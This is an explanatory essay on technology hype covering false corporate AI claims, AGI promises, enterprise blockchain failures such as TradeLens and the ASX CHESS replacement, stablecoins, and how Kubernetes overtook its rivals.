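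Engineers may also choose a technology because it will look good in their next job application, which programmers jokingly call "résumé-driven development". Fritzsch and colleagues (2021), in *Résumé-Driven Development*, surveyed 591 software professionals, some of whom both wrote software and hired people. Sixty percent of those involved in hiring agreed that trends influenced the jobs they advertised, and 82 percent of those in technical roles believed that using trending technologies at work made them more attractive to employers.

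The two beliefs reinforce each other. Employers ask for the fashionable tool because good applicants seem to want it, and applicants learn it because employers ask for it. An engineer who follows the trend may be making a sensible career choice, even if the employer ends up with a system that is harder to run than necessary. The survey measured what people believed, but not how often they had chosen the wrong tool or what it cost.

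### False claims about AI

Some exaggeration is illegal. In March 2024 the SEC announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false statements about their use of AI. Delphia had falsely told clients that it used their data in its AI investment models. The two firms paid a combined $400,000. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. He had raised more than $40 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the prosecutors, the automation rate was effectively zero, and workers in the Philippines were placing the orders by hand.

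The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) handles deceptive claims to customers. In September 2024 it announced a group of AI cases, including one against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it was as good as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The FTC said testing showed the tool was only 53 percent accurate on general writing, barely better than chance.

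In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, a writing assistant it had accused of helping users produce fake reviews, citing the Trump administration's policy of removing burdens on AI. The complaint was mainly about what customers might do with the product, so the reversal doesn't mean companies may now lie about what their AI can do.

These cases concern statements that were false when the company made them. If workers are typing in orders by hand, the orders are not automated, even if the company automates them later. Forecasts are much harder to punish. US securities law gives listed companies considerable protection for statements about the future if they attach proper warnings, and a forecast that turns out wrong isn't fraud if the person making it believed it. A careful promoter can therefore exaggerate freely about a future product while describing the current one truthfully.

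### Promises about artificial general intelligence

The largest promises about AI concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning a system that can do any intellectual task a human can. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that these promises work differently from ordinary hype, which is short-lived because a product arrives and people can try it. He calls them "deep hype": they promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so nobody can check them now, and they can keep attracting money for much longer. A company that promises a better insulin can fail a trial, but because AGI is a vague goal, a company pursuing it can change the definition or move on to another use.

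He connects this with venture capital, which depends on stories about enormous future markets. He argues that a company can raise money without a clear goal, citing OpenAI, which raised the largest single funding round of any private technology start-up while experts still disagreed about what AGI was. His point is fair, but investors could also see that ChatGPT was gaining users quickly. The funding round alone doesn't show how much they were paying for ChatGPT and how much for AGI.

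Some promises about AGI have dates. In a clip that opens Hendrix's *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* (2026), Elon Musk says that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027. People may still argue over what "smarter" means. Belsunces Gonçalves also describes AGI as lacking technical feasibility. Rapid progress in AI makes that a poor basis for his argument, but the argument doesn't need it, because promoters can gain from an uncheckable promise even if it later comes true.

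Whether warnings about AI are also hype is a harder question. Sramek and Yatani think that talk of catastrophe, including the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development, draws attention and investment to AI. A warning that a product could end civilisation does imply that the product is powerful. But if praise for AI and a demand to stop building it both count as hype, it is hard to think of a claim about AI's future that would not. It is safer to judge each warning, like each promise, by whether the evidence at the time supported it.

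### Journalists, academics and critics

Journalists gain from bold claims because readers click on them. Jascha Bareis, a political scientist on the panel that Hendrix interviewed, described a reporter who sees a very big statement from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants people to read the article. The reporter can spread the statement without believing it. Marché Arends, an investigative journalist on the same panel, was harsher, calling many of her colleagues "stenographers".

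Academics compete for publications and grants, and a fashionable subject helps with both. Sramek and Yatani, who work on human-computer interaction, say the main conference in their field included hundreds of papers on new uses of generative AI in 2024. They compare academics to early investors in a technology. They are arguing from experience, and the number of papers isn't enough to prove their point, since researchers ought to study a technology that millions of people have started using.

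Critics also have audiences to please. David Gerard, whose objections to the hype cycle appeared earlier, has written a book attacking blockchain. Short sellers, who bet that a share price will fall, can make money from bad news. Belsunces Gonçalves and Bareis helped to found a new academic field, Hype Studies, which held its first conference in September 2025 and will have more to study if hype is widespread. Bareis admits that criticism can add to hype by keeping attention on the claim. A critic's prediction that a technology will collapse "eventually" is also as hard to disprove as a promoter's undated prediction that it will succeed.

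### How much do incentives explain?

An incentive to exaggerate does not make a claim false, but it does make the claim less informative. Start with the rough estimate that 40 percent of technologies in the trough recover. Suppose promoters praise 95 percent of those that will recover and 90 percent of those that won't. After hearing the praise, a buyer should put the chance of recovery at

(0.40 × 0.95) / (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.90) ≈ 41 percent,

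which is almost where the buyer started. A tester with nothing to gain, who approves 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second, would raise the estimate to about 73 percent. The same sum applies to a critic who condemns nearly everything.

It is much harder to say how much of a boom the incentives cause. Founders wanted money and executives wanted higher share prices in 2015 as much as in 2017, so these motives can't explain the timing of the blockchain boom. Cheng and her co-authors found that blockchain announcements followed the price of Bitcoin with a small lag, and that investors reacted more strongly when Bitcoin was doing well. Companies seem to have taken advantage of existing excitement, although their announcements may have added to it. *I Am a Blockchain Too* also acknowledges that some hidden factor may have been involved.

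To measure how much incentives contributed to a boom, researchers would need to see the same technology arrive in a world where nobody profited from exaggerating it. No such comparison exists for blockchains, Kubernetes or generative AI. The share-price studies show what an announcement was worth to sellers, and Wang's study shows what executives received, but neither can show how much of a boom came from self-interest and how much from honest enthusiasm.

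### The argument that hype is useful

Some scholars think innovation would be much harder without hype. Many technologies succeed only if several groups invest at once. For example, a new kind of chip needs software, but nobody will write the software unless they expect people to buy the chip. A shared promise can get all the groups to invest together before the evidence exists.

Suppose each of several companies must spend $1 million on a new technology and will get back $3 million if enough of the others join in, but nothing if they don't. Investing is worthwhile only if a company thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that enough others will join. If it puts the chance at 20 percent, it expects to lose $400,000 and stays out. If a confident public promise raises that estimate to 50 percent, it expects to gain $500,000. The promise has then made everyone better off, and it could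 have done so without containing any false statements.

This example assumes that the technology will work if enough companies invest. If there is only an even chance that it will, a company with a 50 percent chance of being joined by the others should expect to lose $250,000. A promoter who says the technology is certain to work can still persuade the company to invest by leading it to expect a $500,000 gain. The need for coordination is therefore a good reason to make public promises, but a much weaker reason to exaggerate them.

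Defenders of hype can argue that people would ignore a modest promise when so many others are exaggerated. They can also argue that a boom based on bad forecasts may still leave something valuable behind. Investors in the dot-com boom paid for networks that later companies used. Much of the benefit went to people who had never owned dot-com shares, while investors who had bought near the peak took the losses.

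## What became of blockchains?

During the boom of 2017, "blockchain" could mean either the open networks behind bitcoin and other digital currencies or the enterprise blockchains that promoters expected to take over record-keeping at banks, shipping lines and stock exchanges. The open networks have since grown much larger, mainly as places to speculate and to hold digital dollars, while many of the best-known enterprise projects have closed. One technical reason is that a blockchain lets strangers on the internet keep shared records without having to trust one another, while companies can often rely on contracts and lawyers instead.

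### How a blockchain reaches agreement

A digital coin is only data, so its owner could copy it and spend it twice. Banks prevent this by keeping the official record of everyone's balance. Bitcoin has no bank, so thousands of computers each keep a copy of the record, and they need a way to agree on which payments came first. When Ana pays Ben in bitcoin, this happens:

1. Ana's software writes the payment, signs it with a secret key that only she holds, and sends it to other computers on the network, which pass it on.
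2. Each computer checks the signature and makes sure Ana hasn't already spent the coins.
3. Computers called miners gather waiting payments into a block. They add the hash of the previous block, a short code calculated from its contents that changes completely if anyone alters a single character.
4. The miners race to find a number that gives the new block a hash below a certain target. They can only guess. The software adjusts the target so that somebody succeeds about every ten minutes.
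5. The winner sends out the block and collects a reward in bitcoin. The other computers check it, which takes almost no time, and the race for the next block begins.
6. If two miners win at nearly the same moment, two versions of the record exist for a while. The computers switch to whichever version comes to contain more work.

This method is called proof of work. To undo an old payment, a cheat would have to redo the guessing for that block and every block after it, faster than everyone else is adding new ones. If the cheat has a share q of the network's computing power, and q is less than half, the chance of ever catching up from z blocks behind is

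(q / (1 − q))^z

A cheat who has 10 percent of the network's computing power and is six blocks behind has about a 1 in 530,000 chance of catching up. The chance rises to about 9 percent for a cheat with 40 percent of the power, and one with more than half will eventually succeed. Careful sellers therefore wait for six blocks, or about an hour, before handing over anything valuable.

The system as a whole also processes payments slowly. If a block holds about a million bytes and a typical payment takes up 240, each block has room for about 4,200 payments, or seven a second. *Do you need a Blockchain?*, a paper by Wüst and Gervais, two computer scientists at ETH Zurich, gives the same figure and compares it with Visa's peaks of more than 50,000 a second. It also cites an estimate that bitcoin could reach about 66 a second without becoming less secure. Adding more miners wouldn't help, because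 the software makes the puzzle harder whenever the guessing speeds up.

Some newer networks handle thousands of payments a second, usually by requiring more powerful computers, so fewer people can afford to help run them. Ethereum, the second-largest network, gave up proof of work in September 2022. Its participants now put down a deposit they can lose if they cheat, and the change cut its electricity use by more than 99 percent.

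An enterprise blockchain can skip mining because its members know who is taking part. One member proposes a block and the others vote on it, usually in two rounds. To withstand f members that cheat or crash, the standard method needs at least 3f + 1 members. A group of ten can cope with three such members and needs seven votes to approve a block. Voting is much faster than mining but becomes unwieldy in a large group. If every member sends a message to every other, ten members exchange 90 messages in a round and a hundred exchange 9,900.

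### When an ordinary database does the job better

A single organisation can change its database without getting anyone else to agree, so a database is nearly always faster and simpler than a blockchain. Wüst and Gervais worked out when a blockchain is worth the extra trouble. A database is enough if only one party writes to the record, if the parties trust one another, or if they can all rely on an outsider who is always online to keep the record for them. A blockchain makes sense when several parties need to change a shared record, don't trust each other and can't agree on anyone to keep it. They need an open network like bitcoin's if strangers may join, but an enterprise blockchain will do if the members are fixed and known.

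Gerard (2018), in a review that borrows the paper's title, *Do you need a Blockchain?*, called this advice "mostly good and plausible" but still too optimistic about blockchains. Yet Wüst and Gervais were already sceptical about tracking goods through supply chains, one of the most popular ideas of the time. Skuchain, a supply-chain start-up, admitted to them that a single trusted record would be enough for most of its features. A shared record may also show competitors how much a factory is producing and when.

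Their more basic objection is that a blockchain protects data only after somebody has entered it. If 90 boxes arrive at a warehouse and a dishonest worker records 100, every copy of the blockchain will permanently show 100. Companies that don't trust the people entering the data therefore can't rely on the blockchain to know what is in the warehouse, and companies that do trust them can share an ordinary database. Wüst and Gervais allowed that this could change if someone found a secure way to connect physical goods to the digital record.

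The test leaves room for argument about whether companies can agree on a record-keeper. Competitors might accept one in principle and still spend years arguing over who it should be. Promoters of enterprise blockchains hoped the technology would let companies avoid that argument.

### Forecasts from 2015 to 2019

The most widely repeated forecast of the period came from the World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015), which surveyed 816 executives and experts in information technology. It asked when each of 21 events would happen, including blockchains storing 10 percent of world GDP. About 58 percent expected this by 2025, and the average date was 2027, excluding respondents who answered "never". Respondents thought only one of the other events, an AI joining a company's board, was less likely to happen by 2025.

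Later versions of the forecast left out its uncertainty. The Department of Justice Canada's *More than Money*, a collection of forecasts that software had extracted from other documents, states plainly that 10 percent of world GDP will be on a blockchain by 2027. Deloitte's *Blockchain*, a page promoting the consultancy's services, correctly reported that a majority of those surveyed expected this by 2025, but changed "10%" to "at least ten per cent" and omitted the later average date.

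GDP is a year's income, so it is hard to say what storing it would mean. The Forum's example divided the total worth of bitcoin by world GDP. It put bitcoin at around $20 billion, or 0.025 percent of GDP, but the roughly 14 million bitcoins that existed in early 2015 were priced below $300 each, so they were worth only about $4 billion. By the same method, all cryptocurrencies together came to between 3 and 4 percent of world GDP in October 2025, when bitcoin passed $120,000. That was far more than in 2015 but still well short of the forecast for 2025, even at a time of very high prices.

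In the Forum's survey, 73 percent of respondents also expected a government to collect tax through a blockchain for the first time by 2025. Ohio let businesses pay taxes in bitcoin from late 2018, but a payment company converted the money and gave the state dollars. This fulfils the prediction if the tax only has to be paid on a blockchain, but not if the government must also receive it on one. Few businesses used the service, and Ohio suspended it within a year.

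According to CryptoSlate's *Cisco Expects $10 Billion Blockchain Market by 2021*, the research firm IDC predicted that yearly spending on blockchain would grow from $2.1 billion in 2018 to $9.7 billion in 2021. In 2021, IDC put that year's spending at $6.6 billion, about a third less than it had predicted but still about three times the 2018 figure.

Gartner first put blockchain on its main chart of emerging technologies in 2016, close to the peak, and expected it to reach the plateau in five to ten years. Blockchain was just past the peak in 2017 and further down the slope in 2018, and both times Gartner still put the plateau five to ten years away. By 2019 Gartner had given blockchain its own chart and expected the market to start climbing out of the trough by 2021. The ten years Gartner allowed in 2016 have now passed, and enterprise blockchains are still far below the 30 percent adoption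 that Linden and Fenn associated with the plateau. They were hardly used even when the excitement was greatest. In a Gartner survey published in 2018, 1 percent of chief information officers said their organisation had adopted blockchain in any form.

Gartner predicted in 2017 that blockchain would add about $176 billion in business value by 2025 and more than $3.1 trillion by 2030. There is no agreed way to measure that value, so the forecasts are hard to prove wrong.

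| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of world GDP on blockchains (majority of those surveyed) | 2015 | 2025 | Missed; under 4 percent in October 2025 |
| The same (average answer) | 2015 | 2027 | Not yet due; would need about $12 trillion |
| A government collects tax through a blockchain | 2015 | 2025 | True only on a loose reading |
| $9.7 billion in yearly spending | 2018 | 2021 | Missed by about a third |
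| Blockchain reaches Gartner's plateau | 2016 | 2021 to 2026 | Missed for enterprise blockchains |
| $176 billion in business value | 2017 | 2025 | No agreed measure |

Other claims had no deadline to check them against. The World Economic Forum's *Blockchain* (2017), a press release, suggested that the technology could "soon" bring about an internet era more disruptive than the current one. Two years later, the Forum's *Building Value with Blockchain* (2019) told companies that blockchain was "just one option" for going digital and offered a method for working out whether it was worth the investment.

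Business opinion was cooling too. In Deloitte's *Global blockchain survey* (2018), 44 percent of American respondents called blockchain overhyped, up from 34 percent in 2016. Deloitte took this as a sign that pragmatists were replacing enthusiasts. That may have been true of some companies, but Deloitte was selling blockchain services and could have explained almost any loss of enthusiasm in the same encouraging way.

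### TradeLens

In January 2018 IBM (2018) and the Danish shipping company Maersk announced a joint venture to put the paperwork of world trade on a blockchain. Freight forwarders, port operators, customs officers and a shipping line all handle a container on its way from a factory to a foreign shop, and each keeps its own records. The platform, later named TradeLens, would let them all see the same documents and track the container.

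Maritime Professional's *Maersk, IBM to Launch Blockchain Joint Venture* (2018) reported that the two companies' blockchain platform was meant to save billions of dollars. Fortune (2018) linked the platform to a 2013 World Economic Forum study, which estimated that smoother border administration and information-sharing could raise world GDP by nearly 5 percent and trade by 15 percent. The estimate covered improvements made by any means, so it gave little indication of how much a blockchain would contribute.

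TradeLens did have one task for which a blockchain was a plausible choice, which was handling bills of lading. A bill of lading is a document that entitles its holder to collect the cargo. If two people hold valid copies, both can claim the goods, which is much the same problem as spending a coin twice. According to *Maersk and IBM pull the plug on TradeLens*, an article in the trade-finance magazine GTR, the platform's core product was an electronic bill of lading on a blockchain.

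Maersk's competitors were wary from the start. The Register (2018) reported that executives at two of them, Hapag-Lloyd and CMA CGM, had warned against platforms that a single company controlled. CoinDesk's *IBM and Maersk Struggle to Sign Partners to Shipping Blockchain* quoted Marvin Erdly, the head of TradeLens at IBM, acknowledging that without the other shipping lines, "we don't have a product."

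Most of the rival carriers then joined TradeLens. FreightWaves' *TradeLens global data-sharing platform shuttering* reports that CMA CGM and MSC joined in May 2019, and Hapag-Lloyd and the Japanese-owned line Ocean Network Express in July. IBM (2021) did not announce until June 2021 that the latter two had finished connecting their systems. GTR reported that by the end TradeLens had more than 300 members and carried information on more than 65 percent of container trade. The common explanation that it failed because rivals refused to join therefore fits its first year but not its last.

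Maersk (2022) announced in November 2022 that TradeLens would close. It said that it and IBM had built a workable product but that "full global industry collaboration has not been achieved", so TradeLens could not meet its financial targets as an independent business. It did not say how much money the companies had lost. In comments to the news service ShippingWatch, quoted in iStart's *Maersk, IBM abandon blockchain platform*, Maersk blamed central players' unwillingness to share the necessary data, which a shipping line could withhold even after joining TradeLens.

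Maersk had a reason to blame other companies, but outside accounts also point to business problems more than technical ones. PierNext's *The closure of TradeLens*, from the Port of Barcelona, notes that the platform won over the shipping lines but not enough of the exporters and freight forwarders it was meant to serve. Lin (2025), in *Blockchain Business Model in Container Shipping*, a master's thesis at National Taiwan University, attributes the failure to the platform's business model and ownership. Najati, in *Exploring the failure factors of blockchain adopting projects*, applies the economist Elinor Ostrom's finding that people look after shared resources, such as fisheries, better when they help make the rules. Najati blames weak participation, unclear governance and fears about confidentiality.

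A blockchain could stop one member from secretly changing another's records, but it could not make a competitor comfortable with a platform that Maersk partly owned, or make a freight forwarder willing to pay for it. Hapag-Lloyd also helped to found a rival blockchain network, the Global Shipping Business Network, which suggests that it did not object to sharing data on a blockchain itself.

Other trade platforms closed too. We.trade, a blockchain platform backed by IBM and owned by 12 European banks, had closed in June 2022 when it could not raise more money. HSBC also shut Serai, an unprofitable online trade platform for small businesses. GTR doesn't describe Serai as a blockchain project, so these platforms may have failed partly because digital trade platforms of any kind are hard to sell.

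### The Australian stock exchange

The technology itself was a much bigger problem in Australia. The exchange operator ASX runs CHESS, a 1990s system that records who owns Australian shares and completes trades by exchanging shares for money. In December 2017 ASX announced that it would replace CHESS with a blockchain-style system, or distributed ledger, built by the American company Digital Asset (ASX, 2017). It expected customers to save money and develop new services. Digital Asset's chief executive, Blythe Masters, called the decision "the first meaningful proof" that the technology could live up to its potential, after so much hype. ASX also agreed to invest $3.5 million in its supplier.

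Five years later, ASX (2022) paused the project, apologised and wrote off A$245–255 million before tax. Trading firms had spent about another A$100 million preparing their own systems, according to an estimate in Finextra's *ASX takes A$250m hit after scrapping DLT-based Chess replacement project*.

The best account of what went wrong is Accenture's *ASX CHESS Replacement Application Delivery Review* (2022), which ASX commissioned. Sending each change to the ledger and back made the system slow, and the delays caused further trouble when many trades affected the same record. For example, if a broker sells one company's shares for the same account in three trades at almost the same moment, all three have to update that account's holding. The first update succeeds, but the other two fail and have to be retried because the holding has changed since they read it. These failures become more common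 as updates take longer.

The designers tried to get round the problem by grouping trades into batches, but the ledger limited the size of a batch. If part of a batch failed, staff might have to repair the record by hand. In tests of settlement, the stage at which shares and money change hands, runs of more than 100,000 transactions failed because of data problems or timeouts. Planned repairs would affect about 45 percent of the functions that Digital Asset had already delivered.

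Accenture also asked what the ledger was for. ASX would remain the "central source of truth and final arbiter of outcomes", which removed many of the benefits of distributing the record. Everyone who trades Australian shares already relied on ASX to keep the record and would still have done so under the new system, and Wüst and Gervais recommend a database in that case. ASX could reply that it wanted to give customers their own copies of the ledger later, so that they could build services on it. Accenture acknowledged that the design kept this option open, but doing so made the system slower.

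The ledger caused only some of the trouble. Accenture found that the code was of high quality but the management was poor. ASX and Digital Asset worked separately, disagreed about what the system had to do and had different ideas of how far along it was. A conventional project could have gone wrong in the same way. It is reasonable to blame the blockchain for the processing delays and some of the complexity, and the companies for letting the problems go on for so long, but Accenture's review can't show how much of the A$250 million is due to each.

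ASX had also misled investors about the project's progress. In February 2022 it said the project was "progressing well", although it had rated it "red" internally, according to Financial Standard's *ASX to pay $23m, admits misrepresentation over CHESS replacement*. Six weeks later it warned of a likely delay. ASIC, the Australian regulator, reports in *ASX ordered to pay $20.5 million penalty for misleading conduct* (2026) that ASX eventually admitted the February statement was misleading, and that a court ordered it to pay A$20.5 million plus A$3 million towards ASIC's costs. ASIC dropped its complaints about two other statements as part of the settlement.

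ASX (2023) chose a packaged product from Tata Consultancy Services for its second attempt, and hired Accenture to help install it. iStart's *ASX BaNCS on TCS for Chess replacement* describes the product as a more traditional database that ASX could add blockchain support to later. The first part cost an estimated A$105 million to A$125 million and went live on 20 April 2026. In its first week it received more than 18.5 million trades without an outage, according to ASX's *CHESS Release 1*. However, this part handles only clearing, when the exchange works out who owes what to whom. The earlier system failed its tests on settlement, which ASX expected to follow in 2028 or 2029 when it chose the new product.

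A similar system has worked elsewhere. Since 2021 the American company Broadridge has used Digital Asset's programming language to run a ledger for repos, which are short-term loans secured on bonds. By 2023 it was handling more than $1 trillion of repos a month. Banks in the repo market deal directly with one another and each keeps its own records, so a shared ledger saves them from reconciling two versions of every loan, whereas ASX's customers already had one official record.

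### Did 90 percent of company projects fail?

No study seems to have followed a representative group of company blockchain projects and found that nine out of ten failed, though critics often say so. DT Next, for example, gives no source for its statement that about 90 percent of enterprise blockchain solutions had failed by mid-2019.

Two Gartner forecasts from 2019 may have helped to create the claim. In May, Gartner predicted that 90 percent of supply-chain blockchain projects would suffer "blockchain fatigue" by 2023. In July, it predicted that 90 percent of existing enterprise blockchain platforms would need replacing by 2021. The date and percentage of the July forecast match the claim well, but a company that replaces its software hasn't necessarily abandoned the project. Both were also predictions, so neither could show what had already happened by mid-2019.

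Another possible origin is Deloitte's 2017 analysis of blockchain software on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It found that only about 8 percent of more than 86,000 projects were active. But anyone can start a GitHub project in a few minutes, and individuals, not companies, created most of these.

The true failure rate depends heavily on what counts as failure. Suppose companies start 100 blockchain projects. Sixty are short trials that end as planned, 30 are meant to last but close, and ten are still running. Ninety percent are no longer in use, but among the projects meant to last, the failure rate is 75 percent. Najati's list of failed supply-chain projects includes Walmart Canada's system for tracking freight and invoices, yet the company has reported that the system cut the share of disputed invoices from about 70 percent to under 2 percent. If researchers can't agree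 whether that project failed, an exact percentage for the whole field means very little. The closures of TradeLens, we.trade and the ASX project are much better evidence that enterprise blockchains disappointed, although a failure rate can't be calculated from them.

### Bitcoin, stablecoins and tokenised funds

Digital currencies are the best argument against calling blockchains a failure, though many promoters of enterprise blockchains had tried to distance themselves from them. Bitcoin, which some people called a passing fad in 2015, has run almost without interruption since 2009 with no company in charge. Its price rose from under $300 in early 2015 to more than $120,000 in October 2025, and Americans have been able to buy it through ordinary investment funds since January 2024.

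Bitcoin's anonymous inventor described it in 2008 as a system of electronic cash, but few people use it that way. Its price can fall by half in a year, which makes it a poor way to pay regular bills such as rent. In the US Federal Reserve's household survey for 2021, a boom year, 11 percent of adults said they had held cryptocurrency as an investment, and 2 percent said they had used it to buy something or make a payment. El Salvador made bitcoin legal tender in 2021 and required businesses to accept it, then dropped the requirement in early 2025 as part of a deal with the International Monetary Fund.

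Stablecoins avoid that problem. A customer gives an issuer such as Tether or Circle one dollar and receives one token, which can change hands on a blockchain at any hour. The issuer keeps the dollar in bank deposits or short-term government debt and promises to pay it back when someone returns the token. About $5 billion of stablecoins existed at the start of 2020, and more than $300 billion in October 2025. The business can be very profitable because the issuer keeps the interest, which at 4 percent is $4 billion a year on $100 billion of reserves. Tether reported a profit of more than $13 billion for 2024, though part of that came from gains on its gold and bitcoin.

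Most stablecoin transfers have nothing to do with shopping or wages. Moving $1 million between two exchanges ten times adds $10 million to the total without paying anybody. McKinsey and the data company Artemis estimated that genuine payments came to about $390 billion a year in 2025, or about 1 percent of roughly $35 trillion in transfers. That is still a large sum, though a tiny share of the world's payments, and some of the users have few good alternatives. A worker abroad can send dollars home on a Sunday, and a family in a country with high inflation can keep savings in dollars without an American bank account.

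Stablecoins are an awkward case for Wüst and Gervais's test. Every holder trusts the issuer to keep the reserves, and Tether and Circle can freeze tokens, so the issuer could in principle keep the balances in an ordinary database. But then each user would need an account with that issuer, and every exchange would need a separate connection to it. On an open blockchain, programmers don't need anyone's permission to build a service that accepts the token. The blockchain is useful as a practical way to provide a shared standard, even though it doesn't remove the need for trust.

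Tokenised funds similarly hold ordinary assets, usually short-term US government debt, and record investors' shares on a blockchain. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, launched one in March 2024, and it held more than $1 billion within a year. Tokenised funds holding US government debt had grown to roughly $9 billion by the end of 2025, about a thousandth of the more than $7 trillion in American money-market funds, their conventional equivalent.

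In July 2025 the United States passed the GENIUS Act, its first federal law on stablecoins. The law requires issuers to back every token with cash or safe short-term assets and to publish the make-up of their reserves each month. It bans them from paying interest to holders. If an issuer goes bankrupt, holders get paid before other creditors. The law takes effect no later than January 2027. It gives stablecoins a firmer place in the financial system, but also makes their issuers more like the regulated institutions that early supporters of bitcoin wanted to do without.

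The losses of 2022 show why Congress was worried about reserves. TerraUSD was a stablecoin with no dollars behind it. Holders could exchange one token for a dollar's worth of newly created Luna, a second cryptocurrency. When Luna traded at $80, each exchange created one-eightieth of a Luna. In May 2022 holders rushed to leave, and by the time the price had dropped to one cent, each exchange created 100 Luna. The added supply pushed the price down further. The two currencies lost about $40 billion in value within days.

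In November 2022 the exchange FTX went bankrupt with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. The customers had left their coins with a company and trusted its private records, so the blockchains themselves had not failed. FTX's bankruptcy plan eventually offered most of them more than the dollar value of their holdings on the day the exchange collapsed, but they missed the large rise in prices that followed.

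Ordinary buyers often did badly even when no fraud was involved. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, estimated in late 2022 that about three-quarters of people who had bought bitcoin through phone apps since 2015 had probably lost money, because most had started buying when prices were high. Those who kept their bitcoin until 2025 would have done much better.

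### The verdict on the four measures

| Measure | Enterprise blockchains | Bitcoin, stablecoins and tokenised funds |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Low, with a few large exceptions such as Broadridge | High for trading and saving, low for payments |
| Value to the user | Seldom enough to justify the extra cost over a database | Considerable for people with poor access to dollars, mixed for speculators |
| Money invested against money earned | Large write-off at ASX; TradeLens missed its financial targets | High profits for big stablecoin issuers; investors' results depend on when they bought and sold |
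| Forecasts against outcomes | Mostly missed | Too high for 2025, despite very fast growth |

These verdicts depend on which promise blockchains are judged against. *Deep Shift* described the blockchain as replacing the need for outside institutions to provide trust in financial dealings. Stablecoins have not done that, since their holders rely on an issuer, on the banks that hold its reserves and increasingly on regulators. But if the promise is that someone with a phone can receive dollars from abroad in a few minutes, stablecoins already make that possible. Bitcoin has likewise done poorly as everyday cash but very well as an investment for those who bought early.

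Enterprise blockchains are harder to defend, because their promoters promised specific savings to specific customers. ASX said its system would reduce costs for the firms that trade Australian shares, but it never launched, and those firms had spent about A$100 million preparing for it.

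## Was Kubernetes oversold?

Companies worldwide run important programs on Kubernetes, so critics can't dismiss it as they might most enterprise blockchains. They mainly complain that vendors and enthusiasts recommended it to companies too small to need it. Google designed Kubernetes after more than a decade of managing containers on a vast number of machines, and a firm with ten servers has few of the problems Google had.

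### How Kubernetes works

An engineer tells Kubernetes what should be running, and the software keeps making changes until it is. Suppose an online bookshop wants six copies of its checkout program, so that customers can still pay if one copy crashes:

1. The engineer writes a short file asking for six copies, each with half a processor core and one gigabyte of memory. This is the desired state.
2. A part of Kubernetes called a controller compares the file with what is actually running. It finds no copies, so it requests six.
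3. For each copy, the scheduler rules out machines that don't have enough unreserved capacity or don't meet some other requirement. It scores the remaining machines and picks the one with the highest score.
4. Software on the chosen machine starts the container and reports back.
5. During the night a machine fails and takes two copies with it. The controller now counts four and requests two more, which the scheduler places on other machines.
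6. On a busy afternoon, another controller raises the desired number from six to ten, and the same process adds four copies.

The Kubernetes documentation page *Controllers* compares a control loop to a thermostat. Someone sets the temperature, and the thermostat keeps measuring the room and turning the heating on or off to reach it. Kubernetes has many of these control loops, each managing one kind of resource.

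Kubernetes's control loops cope well with failure because they act on what is running now. *Borg, Omega, and Kubernetes*, written by Google engineers who built the system, explains that a controller that crashes and restarts picks up where it left off. If an ordinary script stops after adding four of ten copies of a program, somebody may have to work out how far it got.

Kubernetes can't determine whether the desired state is sensible. If a checkout program has a bug that crashes it every minute, Kubernetes will keep restarting it. If an engineer requests more memory than any machine has, the container waits until the scheduler can place it, according to the Kubernetes documentation.

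Automatic repair matters more as a system grows. Suppose a server breaks down once every three years on average. A company with three servers can expect one breakdown a year, which an engineer can deal with by hand, but a company with 3,000 can expect nearly three a day.

Google also wanted to use its machines more fully. Programs that serve the public reserve more capacity than they usually need, to handle surges. Borg, the internal system that came before Kubernetes, lent the unused capacity to jobs that could wait, such as batch data processing. *Borg, Omega, and Kubernetes* reports that this raised Google's use of its machines well above the industry norm. Containers also let Google run only a few operating system versions across all its machines and maintain them with a small staff.

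A small system on Kubernetes needs much of the same machinery as a large one but benefits less from it. Even a company with two servers has to set up storage, permissions, monitoring and networking between its containers. It also has to keep upgrading, because the Kubernetes project releases about three versions a year and supports each for roughly 14 months.

### How Kubernetes beat its rivals

The start-up Docker made containers popular with a free tool released in March 2013. Companies that ran many containers then needed software to manage them, and by the middle of the decade they had three main choices. Docker offered Swarm. Mesos was an open-source project, and Mesosphere sold a product based on it. Google introduced Kubernetes in 2014.

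Kubernetes had pulled ahead of its rivals by 2017. AIwire (2017) reported a survey from that June in which Kubernetes was the favourite by a wide margin, followed by Swarm and then Mesos. The survey came from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the non-profit that oversees Kubernetes, so its respondents may have been more likely to favour it. But the rivals' decisions also suggest that Kubernetes was ahead. Mesosphere added support for it that September, and Docker did so in October. RedMonk's *Docker gets pragmatic, embraces Kubernetes* (2017) described a demonstration in which Docker's users no longer had to choose between Swarm and Kubernetes.

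Kelsey Hightower, a Kubernetes advocate who worked on the project at Google, gives a legal explanation for its success. Google handed Kubernetes to the CNCF in 2015, and Hightower told TechInformed that most competitors "wouldn't touch the platform" until the code, trademark and logo had clear terms of use. Other companies could then build products on Kubernetes without worrying that Google would change those terms. Microsoft and Amazon both announced their own Kubernetes services in late 2017. Swarm belonged to Docker, which made it a riskier choice for Docker's competitors.

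Neutral ownership can't be the whole explanation, because Mesos also belonged to a non-profit, the Apache Software Foundation, from 2013. The foundation retired the project in August 2025, according to its *Apache Mesos* page. Google's money and its experience with Borg probably helped Kubernetes too. Once every large cloud company offered Kubernetes, it was also the safest choice for customers who might later want to switch provider.

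Docker had started the boom, but Increment's *The life and times of Docker Enterprise* (2021) describes how the company struggled to make money from its free tool even as the tool grew rapidly in popularity. In November 2019 Docker sold its enterprise business to the cloud company Mirantis for an undisclosed sum. The sale included some 750 customer accounts, according to TechTarget's *Docker Enterprise spun off to Mirantis, company restructures*. Axios (2019) noted that Docker had recently looked like a promising candidate for a stock-market listing and was now on its third chief executive of the year.

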